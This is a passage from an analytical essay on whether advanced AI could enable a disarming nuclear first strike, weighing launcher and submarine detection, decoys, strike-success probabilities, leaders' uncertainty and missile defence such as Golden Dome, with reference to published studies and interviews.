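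Extra data can even make the problem easier. If one sensor picks up a feature unique to each truck, such as its engine sound, matching that sensor's detections becomes trivial.

The accuracy an attacker needs from approximate methods depends on the attacker's goal. A nuclear warhead can destroy a truck-mounted launcher without landing exactly on it, so a small error in position may not matter. Mistaking two launchers for one could matter a great deal, because it leaves a missile untouched. Approximate methods should therefore be good enough for damage limitation well before they are good enough for a disarming strike.

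The same distinction applies to a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes. Aaronson says robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours. Better methods may be enough to win battles, but a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect.

Lin warns that approximation can also fail, because its guarantees depend on simplifying assumptions and its answer may be far from the best one if those assumptions are wrong. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adds that some problems are so hard that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to them. But neither Lin nor Fearon shows that finding launchers is such a problem.

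### What AI's results in mathematics change

Claims that a problem is intractable usually rest on unproved conjectures, and in October 2026 AI refuted a famous one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. It held that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with n, at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. Cook (2026) reports the result in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had refuted the hypothesis independently, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

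The refutation does not make launchers any easier to find. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result also does not show that P equals NP, so NP-hard problems may still have no method that is fast in every case. But the refutation weakens any claim to certainty. According to Fearon, Geist argues that theoretical computer science lets us "be certain" that AGI cannot solve the fusion problem. That claim is too strong because the theory relies on conjectures that can turn out to be false.

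Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI has confirmed a limit on quantum computers, with a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture restricts how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on most inputs.

AI reasoning is improving rapidly, but it cannot supply missing observations. A mathematician, human or artificial, can settle many conjectures by thought alone, but deducing a submarine's position requires some sensor to have picked up a trace of it. Better reasoning might find faint traces in sonar recordings that present methods miss, but it cannot recover a sound that no microphone picked up. The limit on information is therefore firmer than the limit on computation, which better algorithms and faster machines can loosen.

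An attacker can still try to collect the missing observations. AI might help it design cheaper satellites and underwater drones, or find ways to plant tracking devices on launchers. Gwern gives a civilian example of changing a problem instead of solving it, in which warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are. A working tracker on each of the ten launchers would remove all 30 bits of uncertainty, and the attacker would need very little reasoning to use the locations. The number of such observations an attacker can make depends on the physics of detection, the cost of the sensors and the defender's countermeasures, and no theorem limits it.

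## Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would be complete

Suppose an attacker did collect enough observations to estimate where every enemy weapon was. Its leaders would still have to decide whether to stake their own cities on the estimate. The argument that they would refuse has four premises:

1. A disarming strike must destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons at almost the same moment.
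2. The attacker cannot rehearse the strike against the real target.
3. Its leaders therefore cannot know how likely the strike is to succeed.
4. If the strike falls short, the attacker loses cities.

According to this argument, doubt deters the attacker even if its AI is far superior to the defender's. The argument requires only that leaders cannot be sure enough that the search for hidden weapons has succeeded, even if the weapons can be found and the search is computationally tractable.

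### Small chances of failure across many targets

Suppose a state has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33 per cent, and on average 1.1 survive. If the chance for each target is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 90 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each target would have to be no more than about 1 in 11,000.

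These figures assume that the attacker correctly understands the enemy's forces. But its AI might have overlooked a whole class of hiding places, or mistaken a new kind of decoy for the real launcher. The last column of the table assumes a 5 per cent chance that the whole targeting model is wrong, in which case the strike fails.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 110 if the model may be wrong |
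|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 | 31% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 | 85% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.011 | 94% |

In the top row, nearly all the risk comes from missing individual targets. In the bottom row, most of it comes from the chance that the attacker's model is wrong, and even perfect weapons could not raise the chance of success above 95 per cent. Past a certain point, an attacker with very good AI therefore gains little from better weapons and needs better evidence that its model is right.

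To destroy a target, the attacker also has to locate it, launch a weapon that works, and have the weapon arrive before the target moves or fires. If each target required four steps and each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 110 targets would be about 64 per cent. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts thousands of such steps across a whole strike. He argues that automating the human tasks would not remove the problem, because it would add a great deal of hardware and software that could also fail.

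An attacker could make up for unreliable weapons by using more of them. If one warhead in ten fails for mechanical reasons, sending three to each target leaves only a one in a thousand chance that all three fail. But if the AI has the target's location wrong, all three will miss.

The attacker could also reduce the number of targets by striking without warning in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers this the most feasible version of a disarming strike, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of their submarines at sea. Suppose that four of the ten submarines are on patrol and that the other six, with all 100 launchers, are at twelve known bases. The attacker now has 16 targets instead of 110, and with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of complete success rises from 33 to 85 per cent.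 This seriously weakens the argument for any state that keeps its forces at low alert. The attacker must still destroy the silos, which the example leaves out, before their missiles launch. And if it misses a single base, several launchers may survive.

### Errors that occur together

The calculation for 110 targets treats each miss as a separate accident, but many errors would affect several targets at once. In the extreme case, all 110 attacks succeed or fail together. If the probability of success for each target is still 0.99, the chance of complete success rises from 33 to 99 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance that every weapon survives. The average number of survivors is 1.1 in both cases. Correlated errors can therefore make complete success more likely but leave far more weapons intact if the strike fails.

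The chance of complete success can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. In the middle row of the table, allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong lowers that chance only from 90 to 85 per cent. But if all 110 weapons survive when the model is wrong, the average number of survivors rises about fiftyfold, from 0.11 to about 5.6.

Relying on a single AI system makes such errors more likely, because the same flaw can affect its judgement of every launcher. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that current AI solves difficult problems but makes unexpected, basic mistakes. Weisiger thinks a military AGI might well have blind spots too, especially when first deployed, and that a motivated enemy could find and exploit them. An attacker could compare the conclusions of several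 separately built systems, but the same deception might fool them all if they used the same sensors.

### What an attacker can and cannot test

Fearon contrasts a disarming strike, which happens once, with running a national air traffic system, where controllers handle similar flights every day and can learn from their mistakes. Military planners have to rely on models and simulations, which simplify reality and fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. AGI might improve these models, Fearon says, but it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or "in fact highly misleading".

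However, an attacker can test many parts of the operation. It can measure the accuracy of its missiles on a test range. If it believes it has followed a submarine for two months, it can check whether the boat returns to port when and where the AI predicted. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI system mislocates fewer than one target in a thousand, the attacker would need about 3,000 independent checks without an error. If it checked 100 launchers every day, it could make that many checks in a month.

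But those checks would not be independent, and they would all take place in peacetime. An attacker that correctly guesses a launcher's location thirty times while it spends the month in its garrison learns little about where its crew would drive in a war. The defender can also save some routes, radio procedures and decoys for wartime, so the attacker never sees them beforehand. And if the attacker does not know a launcher exists, it will not record its failure to find that launcher as an error.

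Other parts of the plan are dangerous to test. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could not test malware on the enemy's real command network, because the enemy might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a replica, which could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. A full rehearsal involving thousands of steps carries a similar risk, since an enemy that noticed it might strike first.

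The attacker may not be able to trust its own equipment either. Fearon points out that when a military system malfunctions, its operators may not know whether the cause is an ordinary fault or an enemy intrusion. He thinks this doubt could mildly favor peace if both sides were about equally exposed to cyberattack, because it would make starting any complex operation riskier.

Doubts about whether a first strike would succeed are older than AI, and they arose even for fixed targets. According to Pimpale, a secret US government study in 1983 found that under generous assumptions the new and highly accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying all of them would have been only about 25 per cent. Bunn and Tsipis (1983) argued in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* that people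 were exaggerating the vulnerability of America's own land-based missiles, given how many uncertainties an attack on them would involve.

Neither superpower attempted a disarming strike. This is only weak evidence that uncertainty about whether they could destroy each other's silos deterred them, because both also had submarines and bombers, and their leaders may have been unwilling to start a nuclear war whatever the odds of success.

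### Telling the president

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to suppose that the president was told today that an AI system knew with 100 per cent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might suspect that the system was wrong, and even if he believed it, he might not be certain enough to order a strike that nobody had been able to test. Lalwani doubted that the claim could be justified at all, because the United States would also have to be certain that it had seen through every Chinese countermeasure. Winter-Levy added that the president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief.

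The thought experiment is persuasive about a president today, who would be hearing from a system with no comparable record. His advisers could do little to help. An analyst can examine a photograph of a launcher, but if the AI inferred the launcher's position from faint patterns in millions of sensor readings, no human could repeat the work before the launcher moved again. A future president who had relied on such a system for years might react differently.

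Weisiger argues that greater intelligence cannot remove the risk from war, because opponents learn to avoid being predictable. An AGI might identify the "best possible gamble", but that gamble could still fail. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and diverted forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army.

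Weisiger considers nuclear war separately. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike when nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and when a single weapon that gets through could do intolerable damage.

A disarming strike could be a gamble and still have very good odds. A leader might refuse a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success but accept one with a 99.99 per cent chance. The French example is also evidence against the idea that risk makes leaders hold back, because Germany took the gamble and won.

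### Settling for an incomplete strike

A leader who wants only to limit the damage from retaliation may not need to destroy every target. In the example with 110 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, there is a 90 per cent chance that no more than two survive. An advocate of damage limitation might find that acceptable in a crisis. But the damage would depend on which targets survive. There is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one submarine does, and a single submarine can carry 80 warheads or more.

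Missile defence could intercept some of the warheads fired by surviving forces, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* finds it plausible that a strike and a defence could succeed together. Suppose each launcher in the example carries one warhead, each submarine carries 80, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. The chance that no warhead lands then rises from 33 to about 82 per cent. Half of the remaining risk comes from the ten submarines, because if even one survives, some of its 80 warheads will almost certainly get through.

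These figures weaken the first premise considerably, since the attacker no longer has to destroy everything in the first strike, but they weaken the third premise less. A president who is willing to lose two cities needs to be confident of losing no more than two, and if the AI's model of the enemy's forces is wrong, its forecast of the damage will be wrong too. The attacker also cannot be sure that its interceptors will work, because it cannot test them against decoys that the enemy has never shown.

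Pimpale expects an attacker with cheap AI-designed weapons to keep adding forces until it is certain of success. More warheads and interceptors would reduce the risk of missing individual targets, but would barely reduce the risk that the attacker's model is wrong. Adding different kinds of sensor would reduce that second risk more, because a decoy that looks like a launcher on radar may not sound like one to an acoustic sensor. How much of the remaining risk a leader would accept depends on what the strike could gain.

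### An AI with a long record of being right

Some of the president's doubt might disappear if the AI had been right for years. Suppose he initially sees a 5 per cent chance that its model of China's forces is wrong, and that a wrong model would have a 90 per cent chance of passing each check. After 20 checks without an error, his estimate should fall to about 0.6 per cent. But suppose the flaw would appear only in wartime, because China keeps its best decoys in storage until then. A wrong model would then pass every peacetime check, and his estimate should remain at 5 per cent however many checks it passed.

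A record of correct forecasts on other subjects, such as elections or foreign wars, would be some evidence of the system's good judgement, but in most of those cases no opponent would have been trying to deceive it. The president might trust the system anyway, because people often extend trust from one task to another without asking whether the tasks are alike, and it is hard to contradict an adviser who has been right about everything else.

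AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would not let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or even consult one about it. This may be true of the decision itself, but the president could depend on AI without asking it for advice. For example, a general might show him a map of Chinese launchers that an AI system had produced. Winter-Levy described picking out launchers in large amounts of surveillance data as in many ways a proven use of AI.

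Experience with AI could also make officials more careful. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that as people learn more about AI systems, they may become less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. He adds that, on the evidence so far, nuclear states confident they could retaliate after a first strike seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, the governments most inclined to rely on AI in dangerous ways will be those that already fear for their arsenals, and they also have the most reason to consider striking first.

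### Leaders under fear

Leaders have sometimes accepted terrible odds because they thought waiting would be worse. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although its leaders knew American industry could outproduce theirs in a long war. Pimpale suggests states already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. Fearon does not rule out leaders who would accept such odds. He notes that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to plan for such leaders, and he sees little to do about the danger except make second strikes more robust.

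The step from unknown odds to restraint depends on psychology, whereas the first, second and fourth premises concern weapons, tests and damage. Many people dislike bets with unknown odds, a tendency psychologists call ambiguity aversion, and a leader who shares it will hesitate to order an untested strike. A more confident leader may treat the absence of any known flaw as proof that the plan will work. A president may also never feel the doubt that is supposed to deter him if his staff report a 99 per cent chance of success without the assumptions behind it.

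In peacetime, ambiguity aversion favours restraint, because leaving the enemy alone seems safe by comparison. Winter-Levy thinks this would hold even for a leader worried about losing the AI race. He told 80,000 Hours that states know what a nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad life would be if a rival won that race. In a crisis, the risk of waiting is also unknown, because the leader cannot tell whether the enemy is about to fire. Ambiguity aversion then no longer gives him a clear reason to wait.

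Doubt may therefore deter most reliably in peacetime, when the defender also has time to increase it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects this to favour China. As long as the United States remained "unacceptably uncertain" about a first strike, China could use the delay to strengthen its forces, which would renew the uncertainty and give it more time.

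## Concealment, mobility and decoys with AI on the defender's side

A state can keep its enemy uncertain by hiding its weapons better, and AI can help with hiding as well as finding. A stronger claim is that AI helps the hider at least as much as the seeker, because the hider chooses where the weapons go and knows what they look and sound like, while the seeker usually has to find them from far away. This claim is easier to defend for submarines than for trucks, because seawater absorbs most of the traces a submarine leaves, while a truck on an open road is visible to satellites overhead.

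### What a submarine gives away

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could most plausibly find submarines by using machine learning to combine sonar with magnetic detectors, which register how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and with satellite radar, which might show faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would fill gaps in coverage. Each reading might be too weak to mean anything alone, but several together could reveal a submarine.

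Most of these sensors detect nothing unless they are close to their target. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the limits below. The sonar ranges come from a Chinese study of how well American systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit to the Pacific.

| Sensor | Reach against a submerged submarine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electric-field sensor | Tens of metres | Natural electrical noise |
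| Magnetic detector | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum versions | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Laser on a satellite | Upper layers of the sea only | Cloud, and any object of similar width looks the same |
| Radar on a satellite | Surface traces only | Slow, deep boats leave almost none |
| Sonar array towed by a ship | 1–6 km if the boat is slow, up to 49 km if fast | Noise and changing water conditions |
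| Large sonar array on the seabed | 5–63 km if the boat is slow, up to 90 km if fast | Fixed position, exposed cables |

Because of the cube law, extending a magnetic detector's range from 1 to 6 kilometres takes 216 times the sensitivity. The sonar figures show how much harder a submarine is to detect when it slows down. A hunter can also use active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, but the pulses reveal the hunter's position from much farther away than it can detect anything. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is shortening sonar detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

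In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, improves detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

False alarms limit passive sonar. A search over a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, software that wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000 times raises ten false alarms an hour, in an area that may hold only five submarines. Lowering the sensitivity reduces false alarms but misses the quietest submarines. Stefanick adds that when false alarms are dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI that recognises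 submarines better would reduce false alarms, but a defender can use decoys to create more.

### Hunting in someone else's waters

Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier to detect than American ones and have to pass close to American allies to reach open ocean. Their navies so keep them mostly in bastions, which are home waters protected by aircraft, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors.

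Stefanick estimates how long a hunt in such waters would take. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of either country's bastions. He favours the hunters by assuming that they know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, and are not hunted themselves. Two boats search each patrol area at 10 kilometres an hour. They would cover the whole area in 63 days, but a moving target can slip into water they have already searched, so the chance of having found it after *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63). The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after about 180 days, when the chance for each target reaches 95 per cent.

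A disarming strike requires locating all five submarines at once. On the same assumptions, an attacker would have to search about 290 times as fast to find them all within one day with 95 per cent confidence. Better signal processing could not come close to that by itself, because it would have to extend the detection range from 10 kilometres to about 2,900. The attacker could instead use thousands of hunters, or skip the search by following each submarine from port. Stefanick considers trailing the most plausible option, although it would tie up a large share of the attack-submarine fleet, which numbered 50 in 2022 and would have many other jobs in a war.

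The longer an American submarine hunts in a Chinese bastion, the more likely it is to pass a Chinese sensor. If the defender's sensors detect the hunter at an average rate *a*, and the hunter detects its target at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a/(a + b). A defender that installs enough sensors to make *a* three times *b* will find the hunter first three times in four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past its own side's sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

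Decoys lengthen the search further. The simplest is a recording of a real submarine, played on a loop through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia has advertised a more elaborate one, an underwater drone called Surrogat that has a range of 1,400 kilometres, imitates a submarine and leaves a false trail, though outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. If a hunter meets a decoy every 20 hours of searching and needs 10 hours to dismiss it, a 180-day search takes about 270 days. An AI that could dismiss each decoy in one hour would cut that to 189 days. But shallow water removes the high frequencies that would help to tell a decoy from a submarine at long range, so the hunter has to move closer, which takes time and exposes it to the defender's sensors. The defender can also jam sonar with noise or cut the links that carry sensor data to shore.

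### The twenty-year forecast

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, mainly because a defender can add uncertainty at every stage of search, identification and tracking, and because the United States, China and Russia will probably improve their sensors in parallel. A sensor is easier to install, supply and repair near home than off an enemy's coast, so new technology should protect a country's own submarines before it threatens a distant rival's. AI fits this pattern because a navy can train it on years of recordings from fixed sensors in its own waters, where it also knows which vessels were present.

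He is more confident about American boats, which he calls essentially invulnerable at sea, than about Chinese and Russian ones, whose survival depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States assigns to trail them early in a crisis. His forecast also assumes that all three countries keep improving. It doesn't cover a defender that falls far behind in AI, because he discusses the neural networks of the early 2020s, not a superintelligence that only one side has.

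Other writers expect submarines to lose their concealment. David Stupples, a professor of electrical and electronic engineering, wrote in 2025 that AI, drones and new sensors were making the ocean transparent and that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study looking ahead to the 2050s, suggested in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". China has an undersea surveillance programme called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) cautioned in testimony to a US congressional commission that public information about it is limited and that his conclusions are tentative.

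The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* objects more specifically that underwater drones are so cheap and varied that their designers will always produce new tricks faster than the builders of crewed submarines can counter them. Stefanick had considered drones and concluded that trailing submarines would take too many. Drones trailing submarines in relays across 10 million square kilometres must be able to call each other to take over. If they can signal over 10 kilometres, there must be one every 10 kilometres, or about 100,000 on station, with many more in transit or under repair.

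The objection is strongest against Stefanick's point about the number of drones. Building a hundred thousand is impractical for today's shipyards but might not be for an economy with automated factories. His other difficulties would remain even if the drones were easy to build. A signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres is also loud enough for the submarine to hear, and the defender would see such a fleet being built and could jam it, sabotage it or lure it away with decoys. The defender can also build drones, and those guarding a bastion can recharge nearby and do not need to be quiet.

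### Finding trucks

The chances of finding mobile launchers have improved much more. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, argues that AI, drones and data analytics are making these missiles easier to locate and destroy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and pictures of them could be used to train an image-recognition system.

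An AI system that tracks mobile missile launchers helps an attacker mainly by shortening the time between a sighting and an attack. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres. Covering that area of about 1,260 square kilometres would take about 45 warheads. If faster analysis cuts the delay to 15 minutes, about 11 warheads are enough, but if the launcher also doubles its speed, the attacker needs 45 again. The area is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the delay, so the defender can offset a large gain in the attacker's computing by using faster launchers. The attacker also cannot reduce the delay below its weapon's flight time unless it can redirect the weapon in flight.

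Real launchers need roads or firm ground, so the true area is smaller. Netting over the roads can help make up for this. A warhead with the same reach destroys launchers along 6 kilometres of straight road, so if launchers could be anywhere along 1,000 kilometres of netted road, the attacker would need about 170 warheads. Metal mesh can hide a truck from radar as well as cameras if its holes are much smaller than the radar's wavelength.

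Radar matters because it works at night and through cloud, when crews have traditionally moved. Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled a satellite radar system for tracking launchers and found that it would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. If AI reduced the cost tenfold, as Pimpale expects for space systems generally, it would fall to a few tens of billions, which a superpower could afford, but the countermeasures would remain. According to Lalwani, a later paper by MacDonald describes covering roads with netting, using decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacking the satellites to open gaps in coverage for launchers to move through.

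Russia has reason to consider attacking satellites. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026; LEO is low Earth orbit) reports that Russian analysts are alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which undercut the country's traditional camouflage, and that Russian military thinkers now treat Western commercial networks as legitimate targets. Attacking satellites is the most provocative of the counters because blinding an enemy's satellites could look like preparation for a first strike, so a government is unlikely to do it until a crisis is already severe.

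Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a space radar system from an earlier American proposal could keep track of China's DF-31 launchers if their crews took relatively simple countermeasures. He still thought the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads. Pimpale expects that satellites and image analysis could locate most launchers even after they had dispersed, although the defender could dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly. None of these measures protects a launcher that is still in its garrison during an attack.

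### Deception by design

Geist thinks AI could favour the defender because it can optimise deception. He and Marjory Blumenthal, a colleague at RAND, suggested in 2019 that deception might be AI's "killer app". A defender's AI could simulate how thousands of arrangements of launchers, decoys and ordinary traffic would look to enemy satellites, and pick the one that leaves the enemy most uncertain. Generative AI could also produce false radio traffic or submarine sounds that never repeat, unlike a looped recording. Stefanick expects this to improve on existing decoys but not revolutionise them, since simple recordings already work quite well.

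Decoys can protect a nuclear force even when the attacker's AI is very good at telling them from real launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI scores each vehicle on how much it resembles a launcher. The scores follow bell curves, and real launchers score on average three standard deviations higher than decoys, which makes the AI a very good detector. An attacker willing to miss 5 per cent of the launchers can set a high threshold and will strike about 80 decoys. An attacker that wants to miss only one launcher in 1,000 needs a much lower threshold and will strike about 480. The decoys are effective because a disarming strike must destroy nearly every launcher. Mediocre decoys may be enough to prevent such a strike while doing little against an attacker who only wants to limit damage.

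If better AI doubled the gap to six standard deviations, however, the attacker could miss one launcher in 1,000 and hit only about two decoys. AI can widen the gap only if the sensors record some difference between a launcher and a decoy. A wooden truck is lighter and cooler than a real one, and no support vehicles follow it. A superior AI might notice differences that the defender's engineers never thought of. But where a decoy matches a launcher in everything the sensors measure, even a superintelligence can only guess which is which. The defender can also make its launchers look like decoys or ordinary trucks, which may be easier than building a perfect fake launcher.

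The defender therefore needs good knowledge of the enemy's sensors more than AI as good as the enemy's. It can photograph its own launchers and decoys from aircraft or commercial satellites and correct any differences it finds between them. This is a real advantage, but the enemy may have sensors the defender doesn't know about, and a defender with weaker AI will find fewer of the differences.

Decoys can also weaken deterrence by deceiving an attacker too well. An attacker whose AI confidently mistakes decoys for the real launchers may believe that it has found everything and strike. If it instead knows that decoys exist but cannot tell which vehicles they are, it has reason to hold back. The defender may therefore do best to advertise that it has decoys while hiding which vehicles they are.

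### When the defender is slow

Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of these counters are cheap and need no advanced technology. However, launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a submarine that communicates less to avoid detection is harder to control. Quieter submarines are expensive and complicated because they take precise manufacturing, skilled technicians and years of maintenance. Governments also have to adopt even the cheap counters before they offer any protection.

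Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than most people acknowledge. The Soviet boats were noisier, and the Soviet navy was slow to protect them by changing their machinery or the way it used them. In an interview that Stefanick cites, David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans "could do a body count and know exactly where they were", and said that if a Soviet missile submarine was at sea, an American attack submarine was trailing it.

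Ignorance does not fully explain the delay. The CIA concluded in the 1970s that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to protect its deterrent and at least some warning, yet it remained exposed for years. It eventually closed the gap by retreating to bastions and building quieter submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

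According to Winter-Levy, the American lead never gave the United States the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Jeremiah's recollection suggests that the United States may at times have come close at sea, but the Soviet Union also had well over a thousand missile silos. The episode is therefore good evidence that one part of a deterrent can be vulnerable for years without the whole deterrent failing. It is less reassuring for a country like Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines.

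A lead in AI could be harder to notice than the American lead in sonar. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals could watch the United States fill an ocean with sensors, but might see no change if it suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already collects. A defender that waits for evidence of a breakthrough may therefore act too late. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike, and expects that state to answer each new countermeasure faster than the defender can devise the next. A new class of submarine could not be ready in that time, but decoys, netting and more frequent patrols could, especially if the defender had prepared them in advance.

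## Missile defence and other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon

A weapon that survives a first strike still has to reach its target, and a near-perfect missile defence could stop it on the way. A missile in flight is easier to find than a hidden submarine or parked launcher because it is hot, bright and high above the ground, but the defender has a larger disadvantage in timing. The planner of a disarming strike can study the targets for years and choose when to attack, while a missile defence has less than 30 minutes to stop missiles launched at a time and from directions the enemy chooses. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most experts think the balance between missile attack and defence still strongly favours the attacker.

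### Three minutes of thrust, twenty of coasting

A long-range missile is easiest to see while its engines burn, before it releases its warheads and decoys. This boost phase lasts four to five minutes for a liquid-fuelled missile and three for a solid-fuelled one. *Golden Dome* (2025), a short assessment by the physicist Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives an interceptor roughly 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile. Even if the missile came from North Korea, the easiest case, the interceptor would have to hit it more than 500 kilometres from any site where the United States could base interceptors.

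Putting the interceptors in orbit brings them closer, but each one circles the earth and spends little of its time within reach of North Korea, so most of the fleet is always out of range. A 2025 study for the American Physical Society, chaired by Lamb and co-chaired by Grego, calculated that stopping four liquid-fuelled missiles launched together would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, even if the system fired automatically and assigned only one to each missile. For ten solid-fuelled missiles the number rises to about 40,000.

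After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. The defence has more time in this phase, but it must distinguish the warheads from many more objects, because a light balloon decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path in a vacuum. Spent rocket stages and fuel tanks add to the clutter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of a 2010 study by JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US government. Air drag separates the lightest decoys from the warheads on the way down, but by then only about a minute remains.

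The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for this middle stage. None of their 18 intercept tests up to 2018 included realistic decoys, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019). Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single missile but do far worse against a barrage. Lamb and Grego write that no American system has demonstrated that it can intercept even one warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack.

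Israel's success in intercepting missiles is a poor guide to how well a shield would work against a nuclear attack. Israel and its allies stopped 70 to 80 per cent of the medium-range missiles that Iran fired in 2024, but they had advance warning, and the missiles were crude and carried conventional explosives. Even if a shield stopped 80 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 360 would land.

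A rival can also make missile defence harder. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in flight, so an interceptor cannot simply aim at a predicted point. Other missiles could approach from unexpected directions, or destroy the defender's radars and satellites first. A warhead stationed in orbit could come down with little warning, although the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons there.

### The price of Golden Dome

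In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, broke with a bipartisan policy of defending only against small attacks, such as one from North Korea, and deterring Russia and China with the threat of retaliation.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of that. Defense One (2026) reports that removing them would cut the total to $448 billion, but that the system would then not meet the order's objectives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that even the full version, with several thousand satellites, would let some missiles through in a large Russian or Chinese attack.

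General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gives a much lower figure of $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he says outside estimates misunderstand the Pentagon's design, but the Pentagon has kept that design largely secret and refused to brief the budget office on it. At the high end, Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an expansive system.

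| Source of figure | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
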